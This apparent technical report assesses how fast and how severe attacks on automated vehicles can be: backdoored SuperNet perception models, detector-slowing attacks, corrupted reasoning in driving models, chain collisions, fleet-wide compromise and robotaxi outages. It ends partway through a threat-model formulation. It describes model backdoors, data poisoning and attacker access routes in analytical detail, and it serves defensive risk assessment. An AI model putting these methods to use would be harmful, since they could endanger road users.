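A defender who tests subnetworks at random would need 66 attempts on average to find the backdoor, and up to 250 for the most narrowly targeted versions. If each attempt is independent, a 95% chance of finding it takes about 200 attempts in the average case and 750 in the hardest. Such checks seem feasible, though Georgia Tech described them as not feasible in its announcement of the research. Training a SuperNet often takes more than a thousand hours of GPU time, so a manufacturer that has the resources to train one could probably run a few hundred tests. If its cars use only a handful of subnetworks, it could test all of them.

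The attack requires far more access than one that uses a roadside sign. The attacker must know the SuperNet's structure and how the car chooses between subnetworks, and be able to alter the training. Oygenblik and colleagues suggest three ways to get this access: publishing a poisoned model that others reuse, working inside the company, or infecting its training servers. A successful attacker could affect every car that receives the model.

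The 99% measures how often the classifier gave the attacker's label to an image with the trigger. The experiments used two sets of small photographs, one of everyday objects and one of road signs. To control a car, an attacker would also need the wrong label to get past the tracker and the planner, like any other false detection. Even then, a car that misreads a stop sign may brake for a lorry crossing in front of it.

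### Making perception late

A correct detection can also be dangerous if it arrives too late. Many object detectors propose several overlapping boxes for each object, then compare the boxes and discard the duplicates. The time this takes can grow with the square of the number of boxes, so an attacker can slow the detector by preparing a pattern that produces thousands of boxes for objects that do not exist. Some of these attacks leave the real detections intact, so a monitor that checks only accuracy would miss them.

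Delays in the studies that Gu and colleagues reviewed range from milliseconds to seconds. The Groundswell attack increased the number of boxes from 101 to about 19,000 and processing time from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds. At that setting, the detector found only 18% of the objects it had found before. With a version of the attack that preserved 64% of them, processing took 24 milliseconds. Another attack flipped individual bits in the detector's stored parameters. The longest delay, up to 8.1 seconds, came from DetStorm, a physical attack.

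| Attack | Added delay | Distance covered at 60 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Groundswell, preserving most detections | 9 ms | 0.2 m |
| Groundswell, strongest version | 26 ms | 0.7 m |
| Flipped bits | up to 72 ms | 1.9 m |
| DetStorm | up to 8.1 s | 217 m |

The first two would matter only in a very close case. A delay of 8.1 seconds is longer than any average time-to-hazard calculated or measured so far, and the car could hit something without an attacker having to steer it.

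Small delays can add up if the software processes every image in order. Suppose images arrive every 50 milliseconds, but each now takes 75 to process. After one second, the result for the latest image is half a second late, and the backlog keeps growing. Software that always takes the newest image avoids this backlog but processes fewer images. The same attack can therefore be harmless or serious, depending on how the car's software chooses which image to process next.

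Monteuuis and others tested four attacks on seven hardware platforms and 15 models from the YOLO family of detectors, and their results cast doubt on how practical these attacks are. None worked on a different version or size of detector from the one it was designed for, so a software update could undo the attacker's preparation. Each of three defences also removed the attacks' effect on the number of detections. The evaluation did not include DetStorm, so it did not test that attack's 8.1-second figure.

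Processing times alone do not show how a car would behave. *ReasonBreak* provides some closed-loop evidence on delay, because a model takes proportionally longer to respond when it writes a longer explanation. Corrupted text lengthened the reasoning by more than a quarter for several consecutive steps in 8% of clips with Alpamayo 1 and 20% with Alpamayo 1.5. Teymoorianfard and colleagues report this increase in units of text, not seconds. If the reasoning normally took 100 milliseconds, a quarter more would add 25 milliseconds, about as much as the strongest version of Groundswell adds. The attack never completely suppressed either model's reasoning in the simulator, though it occasionally did in the recorded scenes.

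## How severe one crash is

How quickly an attack causes a crash is a poor guide to how badly the crash injures people. An attack can make a car scrape along a guardrail within a second and a half and hurt nobody, while a slower loss of braking can kill a pedestrian. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard, rates severity, exposure and controllability separately. Severity is how badly the crash would injure people. Exposure is how often the car is in a situation where the fault could cause that crash. Controllability is how likely the people involved are to avert it.

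For injuries, the standard uses the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS). It runs from 0 for no injury through 1 (light), 2 (moderate), 3 (severe but not life-threatening), 4 (life-threatening, survival probable) and 5 (critical, survival uncertain) to 6 (extremely critical or fatal). Berdich and Groza, in *Cyberattacks on Adaptive Cruise Controls and Emergency Braking Systems*, summarise how the standard turns these levels into severity classes:

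| Class | Typical injuries | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| S0 | None | Less than 10% chance of AIS 1 or above |
| S1 | Light to moderate | More than 10% chance of AIS 1 or above |
| S2 | Severe, survival probable | More than 10% chance of AIS 3 or above |
| S3 | Survival uncertain, or fatal | More than 10% chance of AIS 5 or above |

A crash belongs to the highest severity class whose threshold it passes. A one-in-ten chance of critical injury is enough to put a crash in S3, so most people may survive an S3 crash.

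### The driver who can always override

Exposure ratings suit random faults, which cause harm only if they happen at a bad moment, but an attacker can wait for that moment. Berdich and Groza, who assume the attacker is already on the car's internal network, set exposure to its highest class, E4.

Controllability runs from C0, controllable in general, to C3, where fewer than 90% of drivers could avert the harm. Berdich and Groza rate attacks on cruise control and emergency braking C0 because the driver can always override both systems. But as they acknowledge, an attacker could still do damage because a driver who doesn't know about the attack may keep trusting the car, and this undermines the rating. For a hazard with the highest severity and exposure, ISO 26262 requires its strictest safety level if controllability is C3 but no special safety level if it is C0, so assuming an attentive driver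 can remove the requirement entirely.

The experiments described earlier point to C3. An override helps only drivers who notice the problem in time and know what to do. Zhou and colleagues' simulated driver prevented none of the hazards from steering attacks, and averted the original hazard in only 83% of acceleration attacks with commands large enough to notice. One simulated driver doesn't represent the public, but only 7 of Paula and colleagues' 32 real drivers cancelled the false braking before the car stopped.

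### Impact speed and pedestrian deaths

When researchers pool the published studies, about one pedestrian in twenty dies if the car is doing 30 km/h on impact, and one in ten at 37 km/h. The risk rises to half at 59 km/h and to nine in ten at 80 km/h. Each additional km/h raises the odds of death by about 11%. A simple formula fits these figures closely, with *v* in km/h:

risk of death = 1 / (1 + 1.11⁵⁹⁻ᵛ)

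At 50 km/h, the estimated risk is 28%. This average covers people and vehicles that differ a great deal. Tefft (2011) found that a 70-year-old hit at 25 mph faces about the same risk of severe injury or death as a 30-year-old hit at 35 mph. The risk at a given speed also seems to be higher in the United States than in Europe, probably because American vehicles are larger and taller.

Published estimates for 50 km/h vary much more widely. Berdich and Groza cite a review by McKibbin for the Northern Ireland Assembly that found estimates from 7% to 85%, with older papers tending towards the higher figures. Much of this variation comes from how researchers collected their cases. *Literature review of pedestrian fatality risk*, by Rosén, Stigson and Sander, found that every paper written before 2000 relied on data with a large bias towards severe and fatal injuries. Police and hospitals record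 nearly every death but may miss pedestrians who walk away with bruises.

Suppose cars hit 1,000 pedestrians at 50 km/h and 100 of them die, so the true risk of death is 10%. A study that records every death but only one survivor in ten would have 100 deaths among 190 cases, which gives a risk of 53%. Researchers can correct this by counting each recorded survivor ten times. In *Influence of impact speed estimation errors on pedestrian fatality risk curves*, Rosén and Sander name such weighting and a large random sample of German crashes as key reasons for the lower modern estimates.

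Sampling bias probably doesn't explain the whole range. To turn a true risk of 7% into 85%, a study would have to be about 75 times as likely to include a pedestrian who died as one who survived. The victims' ages, the vehicles and errors in the estimated speed must also contribute, as does chance in small samples. *Real-world car-to-pedestrian-crash data from an urban centre* (Schmucker, Beirau and colleagues, 2010) includes 37 pedestrians, most of them badly injured. The average collision speed was 49.5 km/h, and 24% died. Even if the sample had been random, so few cases would be compatible with a risk anywhere from about 13% to 40%.

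The choice of curve can change how severe an attack appears. Berdich and Groza simulated a car with emergency braking approaching a child who runs out from between parked cars. Random false values on the internal network delayed or weakened the braking, and the car hit the child at up to 55 km/h. The researchers rated the injuries on two published scales, one from Richards and one from Davis. The last column applies the pooled formula to the same speeds:

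| Impact speed | Most likely injury (Richards) | Most likely injury (Davis) | Pooled risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | Severe | Light | 5% |
| 44 km/h | Severe | Severe | 17% |
| 49 km/h | Fatal | Severe | 26% |
| 55 km/h | Fatal | Severe | 41% |

Berdich and Groza read Richards as showing that death becomes the most likely outcome above 47 km/h, but the pooled risk of death at that speed is only 22%. The figures probably differ because Richards's are cumulative. A cumulative curve for deaths reaches 50% at the speed below which half of the deaths occurred, not the speed at which half of the victims die. None of the three columns is specific to children. The disagreement matters less for the ISO class than it seems to. If fatal injuries correspond to AIS 5 and 6, as Berdich and Groza assume, the pooled curve puts all three of the faster impacts in S3.

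### A second of lost braking

Consider a car travelling at 50 km/h that can brake at 6 m/s². It needs 16 metres to stop. A pedestrian steps out exactly that far ahead, so a car that brakes at once stops just in time. If an attack delays the braking by *t* seconds, the car uses up part of its stopping distance at full speed and hits the pedestrian at

*v* = √(2*a v*₀*t*)

where *a* is the braking rate and *v*₀ the initial speed, in metres and seconds.

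| Braking delayed by | Impact speed | Pooled risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 s | 23 km/h | 2% |
| 0.5 s | 33 km/h | 6% |
| 0.75 s | 40 km/h | 12% |
| 1 s | 46 km/h | 21% |

A one-second delay turns a near miss into an impact at almost the original speed. The first half-second adds most of that impact speed, but the second half-second adds most of the risk, because risk rises more steeply at higher speeds. The crash reaches S3 severity after a delay of just over 0.6 seconds, or about 13 camera frames at 20 frames per second. The same delay would do much less harm if the pedestrian were a few metres further away.

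### Collisions between vehicles

For people inside a car, the best simple measure of a crash's severity is how much the car's own speed changes in the collision. When two cars of equal weight collide and stay together, each car's speed changes by half the closing speed.

In the forward case from the earlier sections, the attacked car reaches 121 km/h before it hits the vehicle ahead. Because that vehicle is also moving, the closing speed is 65 km/h and each car's speed changes by about 32 km/h. Berdich and Groza deliberately assumed a worst case in which the vehicle ahead is stationary. Applying that assumption here would nearly double each car's speed change, to 61 km/h.

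The injury scale for car occupants comes from Richards's data on side impacts. Injuries are mostly light below a speed change of 24 km/h, severe from 24 to 40 km/h, and fatal above that. The forward collision falls into the severe range, but the scale is probably too pessimistic for these collisions, because it has the same problem with cumulative figures and because the side of a car protects people less well than the front or rear.

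A driver who brakes too late to avoid the crash can still make it much less severe. Braking at 6 m/s² from 2.5 seconds onwards reduces the closing speed to 31 km/h and each car's change in speed to about 15 km/h, within the light range. A study that counts only collisions would record both runs as equally successful attacks.

In a steering attack, severity depends mostly on what lies beside the lane, so equally large false commands can lead to very different crashes. A car that accelerates sideways at 3 m/s² leaves its lane with a sideways speed of only about 8 km/h. If it slides along a guardrail, it may lose little more than that sideways speed, unless it snags or rolls over. If it drifts the other way and hits an equally heavy car head-on, with both travelling at about 97 km/h (60 mph), each loses about that much speed.

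### What the CARLA driving score measures

Many closed-loop studies report no impact speeds at all and summarise each drive in a single score. The one that Sahu and colleagues used comes from CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0*. It starts with the percentage of the route completed and multiplies it by a penalty for each infraction: 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for a vehicle, 0.65 for a fixed object, 0.7 for running a red light and 0.8 for a stop sign. On a completed route, this gives:

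| What the car did | Score |
|---|---|
| Hit one pedestrian | 50 |
| Ran two red lights | 49 |
| Ran four stop signs | 41 |
| Hit two vehicles | 36 |

The formula has no term for speed or injury. The two collisions behind Transfuser's score of 36 in Sahu and colleagues' tests could have been two scraped bumpers or two fatal crashes. Killing a pedestrian lowers the score less than running four stop signs at empty junctions. The formula sets no fixed penalty for driving off the road, but it gives no credit for the distance covered there.

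A system can score very low without a collision. Transfuser lost more than 99% of its score under both continuous blur and continuous strong interference. It had 11 collisions under blur, but under interference it got stuck after about three metres without hitting anything.

Multiplying the penalties also rewarded cars for stopping early. Suppose a car hits one vehicle after each fifth of the route. If it stops just before its second collision, it has completed 40% of the route with one penalty and scores 24. If it continues to just before the finish, it has four penalties and scores 13. CARLA found that participants were using this strategy and changed the formula in March 2025. Under the *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the penalty factor is 1 / (1 + the sum of all penalty points), with 1.0 point for a pedestrian, 0.7 for a vehicle and 0.4 for a red light. The car in the example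 now scores about 26 for continuing and 24 for stopping.

A completed route with two vehicle collisions now scores 42 instead of 36, so scores from the two versions aren't comparable. The new formula still ignores impact speed. *Quantitative Evaluation of Autonomous Driving in CARLA* notes that driving metrics generally cannot compare the severity of different failures.

### Cars that freeze and cars that leave the road

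In *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2026) try to separate "static freezing", in which the car stops and stays put, from "active hijacking", in which it leaves the road or its route. They regard the first as low in severity and the second as high.

Their tests used SimLingo, a vision-language-action model, on ten routes in CARLA, and disturbed one camera frame in ten. Without an attack, the car completed every route and hit nothing. These are the results for five of the six attacks they compared:

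| Attack | Route completed | Off-road rate | Collisions per route | Routes with a blocked car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour changes (NCF) | 0% | 0% | 0 | 100% |
| Images from a diffusion model (DiffAttack) | 5% | 19% | 0.6 | 70% |
| Zeng and colleagues' own (AFM) | 17% | 40% | 1.5 | 60% |
| One-step noise (FGSM) | 42% | 15% | 2.7 | 70% |
| Multi-step noise (PGD) | 23% | 16% | 2.4 | 70% |

The colour changes are the clearest case of freezing, because the car never set off. Ranking the five attacks by route completion alone would wrongly make this one the most damaging.

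The classification fits the other attacks less well. AFM, the example of hijacking, also left the car blocked on 60% of routes. It had the highest off-road rate, but the two simple noise attacks caused more collisions. DiffAttack, which Zeng and colleagues class as freezing, caused about 12 collisions for every full route's worth of driving, compared with about 9 for AFM. The DiffAttack figure is based on only six collisions, but it hardly supports calling the attack low in severity. The study gives no impact speeds, so it is unclear how fast the car was going when it left the road.

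Stopping can also be dangerous, depending on the traffic behind. Suppose two cars travel at 100 km/h, one second apart, and the front car brakes at 6 m/s² for no reason. The driver behind reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes equally hard. The cars collide with a closing speed of 32 km/h, so each changes speed by about 16 km/h. With a two-second gap, they would not collide.

If the vehicle behind is a lorry 20 times as heavy, it barely slows in the collision, and the car's speed changes by about 31 km/h. A car that has already stopped in a motorway lane is in even more danger, because an equally heavy car that hits it at 100 km/h without braking changes the speed of both by 50 km/h, well into Richards's fatal range. An unneeded stop is severe when the traffic behind is too close or too heavy to stop gently, or when the car remains somewhere that others can hit it, such as a live motorway lane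 or a level crossing. A "blocked" rate counts such a stop the same as a car freezing before it leaves its parking space, which is only a nuisance.

### What counts as catastrophic

Researchers use the word "catastrophic" for very different outcomes. Sahu and colleagues apply it to the failures caused by intermittent attacks, although the car completed the route in every run where one frame in eleven was bad. Zeng and colleagues use "catastrophic physical failures" for cases where the car strays more than ten metres from its route. They also use "catastrophic perceptual degradation" for visible damage to an image, which does not itself injure anyone.

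From here on, a catastrophic crash means one in class S3, with a more than 10% chance that somebody suffers critical or fatal injuries. A lane departure, a blocked car or a low driving score does not qualify on its own. The pedestrian crash above becomes catastrophic if braking is lost for a little over 0.6 seconds. It is unclear whether the crashes in the two CARLA studies were catastrophic. The studies would need to report what the car hit and how fast, which the simulator already calculates.

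## Harm to many vehicles at once

Even a catastrophic crash usually harms only the people in one place. An attack can harm many more people if one car starts a chain collision among the vehicles behind it, or if the same fault appears in thousands of cars because they share software or a server.

### A chain collision, step by step

Groza's *Traffic models with adversarial vehicle behaviour* calculates how many cars in a lane crash when an obstacle suddenly appears. In the model, all the cars travel at the same speed *v* with the same gap *b* between them. Every driver has the same reaction time δ, brakes equally hard and never steers around the obstacle. Each driver responds only to the car directly ahead, so the first brakes after δ, the second after 2δ and the *n*th after *n*δ.

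By then the *n*th car has travelled *nv*δ, and it needs a further braking distance *d* to stop. The room available is *n* gaps, so the car crashes if

*nb* < *nv*δ + *d*, which means *n* < *d* / (*b* − *v*δ)

The term *b* − *v*δ is the part of each gap that remains after the driver has reacted. The chain ends once these remainders add up to a full braking distance.

Groza assumes a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at about 6.9 m/s². The attacker makes the speedometers read too low, so that people drive faster than they think, and delays the brake lights, so that the driver behind reacts later. At 90 km/h, drivers who follow the common two-second rule leave 50 metres. In Groza's most severe case at that speed, the attack adds 13.5 km/h and 200 milliseconds, and 53 cars crash. Applying the formula to each change separately shows where that number comes from:

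| Attack | Gap left after reacting | Braking distance | Cars that crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 m | 45.6 m | 3 |
| Brake lights delayed | 7.5 m | 45.6 m | 6 |
| Higher speed | 6.9 m | 60.2 m | 8 |
| Both | 1.1 m | 60.2 m | 53 |

Each change alone causes a few more crashes, but together they use up almost the whole gap, so the result is very sensitive to the exact figures. Increasing the gaps from 50 metres to 52 shortens the chain from 53 cars to 19, and increasing them to 55 metres shortens it to 9. Gaps in real traffic vary by much more than that, so the model is better at showing when chains become long than at predicting their length.

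The 53 crashes also require attacking far more than one car, because the attacker has to alter speeds and brake lights all the way down the line. If a single car stops dead in front of unaltered traffic, the model gives three crashes behind it. If that car brakes normally instead, nobody hits it, because its own braking distance gives everyone behind more room. This is true even when both speeds and brake lights are altered, since drivers cover 48.9 metres while reacting and have 50 metres available. A long chain of crashes requires a vehicle to stop much more abruptly than brakes allow, for example because it has already crashed.

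Later crashes would be less severe. If the wreckage stays where it is, the first car hits it at about 100 km/h, the 27th at 73 km/h and the last at 10 km/h.

### The limits of the two-second rule

Groza proposes two measures of how much an attacker can achieve. The infinite-collision bound gives the combinations of added speed and added delay at which drivers use up the entire gap before they brake. Nothing is then left to accumulate, and the chain continues for as long as more cars arrive. With a two-second gap, the bound is

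(1 + added speed / *v*) × (1.5 s + added delay) = 2 s

An extra half-second of delay or a one-third increase in speed is enough to reach it. The 53-car case is only 39 milliseconds short.

For comparison, Groza cites a pile-up of 259 cars on a German motorway in 2009. It stretched over 30 kilometres, an average of one car every 116 metres, so it was probably a series of separate collisions rather than one chain.

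The other measure, the instant-reaction-collision speed gain, is the extra speed that would make even a driver who reacts instantly hit a stationary obstacle two seconds ahead. Groza's formula gives 20 km/h for a car doing 50 km/h and only 4 km/h for one doing 90. Above 99 km/h no extra speed is needed, because the braking distance is already longer than the gap. At motorway speeds, the two-second rule therefore protects drivers only if the vehicle ahead brakes rather than stopping dead.

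Without an attack, a driver at 90 km/h needs a gap of 3.3 seconds to stop for a stationary obstacle. If an attacker can raise speeds by up to half, Groza recommends a gap of two seconds plus one more for every 25 km/h, or 5.6 seconds at 90 km/h. The unrounded formula gives 6.3 seconds, so this rule of thumb errs on the dangerous side. Groza adds another second if the attacker also delays the brake lights.

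Such gaps would be hard to enforce because a lane that carries at most 1,800 cars an hour at two-second intervals would carry about 570 at 6.3 seconds. Faster reactions would help more. If every car in the 53-car case braked automatically after 0.35 seconds, the delay implied by the UN regulation on automated lane keeping, only one would crash. This would work only if the cars measured the gap with their own sensors and the attacker had not falsified those readings too.

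An attacker who wants a long chain therefore needs control of many cars on the same stretch of road. In Groza's most extreme scenario, the attacker has compromised one car in four. Nobody could plausibly compromise that many one at a time, so the attacker would have to use something the cars share.

### What stands between a server and a fleet

Connected cars receive software updates and remote commands from their manufacturers' servers. An update can change how a car behaves from then on, while a remote command only triggers a function the installed software already has, such as unlocking the doors or, in a robotaxi, pulling over. An attacker who controlled a manufacturer's servers could send either to every car at once, but several barriers limit the effect.

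Manufacturers sign their updates with a secret digital key, and cars reject software without a valid signature, so an attacker cannot install malicious software just by taking over the server. But the signature only proves where the software came from. If somebody inserts malicious code before the manufacturer signs the update, every car will accept it. Remote commands need their own protection, because a command sent through a hijacked employee account can look legitimate.

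Staged release limits how many cars a bad update reaches before anyone notices. If a manufacturer with a million cars starts with 1% of them, a fault that appears immediately affects 10,000 cars. Malicious code that stays dormant until a certain date would pass this stage unnoticed, much like the backdoors described earlier.

Differences in hardware and software also help, since an attack written for one model may fail on another, as happened with the attacks meant to slow down object detectors. This protection weakens as manufacturers install the same computer and driving model across their whole range.

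Finally, engineers can separate a car's driving functions from its connected ones. For example, a gateway between the entertainment system and the brakes can let through only the messages on a short list. The separation can't be complete in a car that receives its driving software over the air, because the updates have to reach the driving computer.

These barriers are not independent. An employee who can sign updates may also be able to skip the staged release, so multiplying the chances of defeating each barrier would make a fleet attack look less likely than it is.

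### From the Jeep recall to the present

The best-known demonstration was in 2015, when the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee over its mobile data connection. *Wired* journalist Andy Greenberg was driving it on a motorway when they cut the transmission, and the car slowed to a crawl in traffic. In a car park they also disabled the brakes. They could turn the steering wheel only at low speed in reverse. They reached the car's internal network from the entertainment system, which was meant to be separate from it, by reprogramming the chip that connected the two.

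Miller and Valasek attacked one car after long preparation. Many others had the same weakness, and Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles in the United States. All of them needed a repair, but nobody showed that an attacker could have controlled them all at once.

Demonstrations in 2025 again achieved either control of driving or access to a fleet. The security firm PCAutomotive remotely turned the steering wheel of a 2020 Nissan Leaf, even while it was moving, but only on one car. Sam Curry and Shubham Shah used an employee account to access Subaru's connected-car service in the United States, Canada and Japan. They could locate, unlock and start customers' cars, but they did not control steering or braking. The Norwegian public transport company Ruter examined a Yutong electric bus and concluded that the manufacturer could in theory stop it remotely, because Yutong had access to the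 bus's power system for updates.

An accident in October 2025 came closer to combining the two. Owners of Jeep Wrangler hybrids reported losing drive power after an over-the-air update, some while driving. The update came from the manufacturer, so checking its signature would not have stopped it.

People have also deliberately interfered with fleets. In 2010 a former employee of a car dealership in Austin, Texas, used its remote immobiliser system to stop more than 100 customers' cars from starting and to set off their horns. In 2022 hackers caused a traffic jam in Moscow by sending dozens of human-driven Yandex taxis to the same address. The attackers did not take control of a moving car in either case.

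No mass-casualty attack on vehicles' driving functions is on public record.

### When robotaxis stop together

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis run by Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in traffic across Wuhan. More than 100 stopped, some in the middle lane of an elevated ring road with traffic passing on both sides, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to get out. The longest wait was nearly two hours, according to local media reports cited in The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. Police blamed a system malfunction and reported no injuries.

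The cause remains unclear. In July, The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026) noted that neither Baidu nor the government had published details. A Chinese commentary, 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) ("A hundred days since Apollo Go broke down in Wuhan"), gives the most specific explanation, which is that the cars lost their connection to Baidu's cloud servers and each stopped where it was to minimise risk. It also mentions several rear-end collisions, which could have happened without injuring anyone. It gives no source for the lost connection or the collisions.

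If the explanation is right, a response meant to make one car safe created a hazard when 100 cars carried it out at the same time. The commentary adds that a draft Chinese safety standard, completed in June, would require automated cars to use their own on-board systems to handle a lost connection.

China responded by suspending new robotaxi licences, as The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* reported in April, and resumed issuing them only after an industry-wide safety review. By 3 August, about four months after the stoppage, Apollo Go was taking passengers in three Wuhan districts, according to Ifeng Tech's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) ("Apollo Go reportedly resumes service in Wuhan").

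Waymo's cars in San Francisco shared a weakness because they relied on the same team of staff to confirm some decisions. A substation fire on 20 December 2025 cut power to about a third of the city and turned off its traffic lights. Waymo had more than 800 cars in the Bay Area, according to Jacobs in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*. The cars were designed to treat a dark junction as a four-way stop. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but sometimes asked staff for confirmation first. In a statement quoted in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), the company said a spike in these requests had delayed the replies and added to the congestion.

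If 30 cars a minute ask for help and staff can answer only 20, 100 cars will be waiting after ten minutes, and the next car to ask will wait five minutes for an answer. An attacker could cause this without breaking into any car, by creating a situation in which many cars ask for help.

Cars can also fail together because they face the same conditions. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, reports that Waymo cars idling in holiday gridlock ran out of charge and blocked traffic for hours.

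These accidents show that one failure can stop many robotaxis at once, and how long operators take to clear the road. They are weak evidence about attacks. The fact that cars stop when they lose a connection does not show that an intruder could make them accelerate. To do that, the intruder would have to get past the signatures and the gateway. An attacker could also choose a time when the harm would be greater than at nine in the evening.

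The lack of injuries in Wuhan also does not show that sudden stops are safe. If each of 100 stops had the same independent risk of injury, seeing no injuries would still be compatible with a risk of up to about 3% per stop. At that rate, 1,000 cars stopping together would injure about 30 people.

### How many stopped cars block a city

*Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles* (Vivek, Yanni and colleagues, 2019) models a larger version of the same event. Hackers disable randomly chosen cars, which stop where they are and become obstacles. The model leaves out crashes and covers only whether the remaining traffic can get past.

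A road is blocked if disabled cars stand close enough together across all its lanes. Vivek and colleagues set the critical distance between cars in neighbouring lanes at 14 metres, twice the length of road that a car takes up in dense traffic. Any closer, and another car cannot squeeze between them. For a road of length *L* with ℓ lanes and ρ disabled cars per kilometre of lane, the probability of a complete blockage is

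*P* = 1 − [1 − (*s*/*L*)^(ℓ−1) × (2 − *s*/*L*)^(ℓ−1)]^((*L*ρ)^ℓ)

where *s* is the 14-metre distance. The inner terms give the chance that one particular set of cars, one from each lane, blocks the road. The exponent counts how many such sets there are. For a one-kilometre road, the formula gives:

| Disabled cars per km of lane | Two lanes blocked | Three lanes blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22% | 2% |
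| 6 | 64% | 15% |
| 13 | 99% | 82% |

Six disabled cars are about seven times as likely as three to block the three-lane road. One disabled car is enough to block a single-lane road.

The formula closely matched the researchers' traffic simulations. About 85% of those simulations ended in a complete standstill, but the share of disabled cars ranged from 0% to 100% across them, so this figure is not the probability that a realistic attack would stop traffic.

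Vivek and colleagues then applied the formula to every street in Manhattan. At about 13 disabled cars per kilometre of lane, or about 30% of the vehicles in moderate traffic, the street network broke into separate pieces, and many places lost access to hospitals and fire stations. With fewer than 2,500 disabled cars on the whole island, more than 95% of streets stayed open. But in one random run with 2,500, over 70% of the streets in the area just south of Central Park were blocked.

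The four largest carmakers each accounted for about 10% of the vehicles registered in New York State. The researchers estimate that disabling all of one maker's cars at rush hour would have a more than 40% chance of splitting the network, and disabling two makers' cars a more than 95% chance. These estimates depend on very heavy traffic. Bumper-to-bumper cars occupy about seven metres each, or 143 per kilometre of lane, and a tenth of that is just above the threshold. The estimates also assume that every car of a given make can be hacked. That was far too pessimistic in 2019, when only about 40 million cars in the United States were connected, but it becomes less so as older cars leave the road.

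The roughly 100 robotaxis in Wuhan were far fewer than the 2,500 cars that left most of Manhattan's streets open. They disrupted traffic mainly because some stopped on fast main roads, where even a partial blockage causes a queue. Vivek and colleagues saw such queues in additional simulations below the threshold, so their blockage formula underestimates the disruption from a small attack.

One suggested defence is to divide cars among separate communication networks. With 20 networks that each serve 5% of the cars, an attacker who broke into one would have a less than 10% chance of splitting the city. This works only if the networks do not share a supplier, a signing key or a software flaw.

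### Rating harm to several vehicles

ISO 26262's severity classes take no account of how many cars crash. EVITA, a European research project on vehicle security that began in 2008, added the number of vehicles. Ruddle, Ward and colleagues, in *Security requirements for automotive on-board networks based on dark-side scenarios*, define its safety classes as follows:

| Class | One vehicle | Several vehicles |
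|---|---|---|
| S0 | No injuries | No injuries |
| S1 | Light or moderate injuries | |
| S2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Light or moderate injuries |
| S3 | Life-threatening or fatal injuries | Severe injuries |
| S4 | | Life-threatening or fatal injuries |

EVITA rates injuries in several vehicles one class higher than the same injuries in one. It rates privacy, financial loss and disruption to operation on separate scales. The Wuhan stoppage would be S0 for safety, if the police are right that nobody was hurt, but S4 for operation, because many vehicles stopped working altogether.

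The severity classes cannot distinguish a serious accident from a mass-casualty attack, because fatal injuries in two cars and in 20,000 are both S4. Anyone comparing fleet attacks therefore needs an estimate of how many vehicles would crash as well as a class. The classes also leave out indirect harm, such as a patient who dies because the ambulance is stuck in traffic. The feasibility of each attack needs a separate rating.

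Published worst-case estimates differ widely because they rest on different assumptions. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog, in *Kill Switch* (2019), warned that a fleet-wide hack at rush hour could kill about 3,000 people in the United States. Justin Cappos, a computer scientist at New York University, told *The Times* in 2017 that a hostile state could kill millions of civilians by hacking cars.

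| Source | Worst case | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Vivek and colleagues | A gridlocked city, no crashes counted | Hacked cars stop and stay put |
| Groza | 53 cars crash in one lane | Every car altered, with an obstacle ahead |
| Consumer Watchdog | About 3,000 deaths | One fleet attacked in several cities at rush hour |
| Cappos | Millions of deaths | A state can attack cars across a whole country |

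Ordinary crash statistics give a rough check on the last two. About 42,500 people died in the roughly 5.9 million crashes that American police recorded in 2022, or about one death for every 140 crashes. At that rate, 3,000 deaths would take about 420,000 crashes. The attacker would need fewer crashes if the cars were travelling at high speed, but would still have to reach a large fleet while many of its cars were moving and get past every barrier described above.

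At the usual rate of about one death per 140 crashes, a million deaths would take about 140 million crashes, roughly one for every two vehicles registered in the United States. Most of those vehicles are parked at any given moment. Even if a tenth were on the road and all of them crashed, one crash in 28 would have to be fatal, five times the usual rate. The figure of 3,000 describes an extreme attack on one very large fleet. Millions of deaths would require control of nearly every moving car in the country, across manufacturers whose vehicles run different software.

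## How a threat model for speed and severity is written down

Estimates for fleet attacks differ widely, and they can be compared only if each one states what attacker it assumes. A threat model sets out these assumptions so that others can check them. For attacks that are both fast and severe, it needs 11 fields. The last column shows example entries for an invented car with driver assistance.

| Field | What it states | Invented case |
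|---|---|---|
| Goal | What the attacker wants | The most severe crash possible |
| Access | What the attacker can reach | The car's internal network |
| Knowledge | What the attacker knows about the system | How the driving software works |
| Permitted changes | Which signals may change, and by how much | Commands and speedometer, within the software's limits |
| Start time | When the attack may begin | Any moment the attacker chooses |
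| Duration | How long it may last | 6 seconds, after which a monitor cuts the attacker off |
| Attack interval | Control steps from one perturbed frame to the next | 1 (every step) |
| Stealth limit | What the attack must not trigger | The software's own alarms |
| Road conditions | Speed, traffic, surroundings, weather | Dry motorway, 100 km/h, guardrail beside the lane, stationary queue visible from 150 m |
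| Who can intervene | People and systems that can correct the car | A driver who acts after 2.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² |
| Harm that counts | What makes the attack a success | Injury, judged by impact speed |

### The attack as a constrained problem

These fields define an optimisation problem. The attacker looks for the attack *a* that does the most harm before a deadline *T*:

maximise the expected severity *S*(*a*, *r*, *d*) of any crash within *T* seconds

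subject to *a* ∈ *A*, size(*a*) ≤ ε and P(alarm) ≤ *p*

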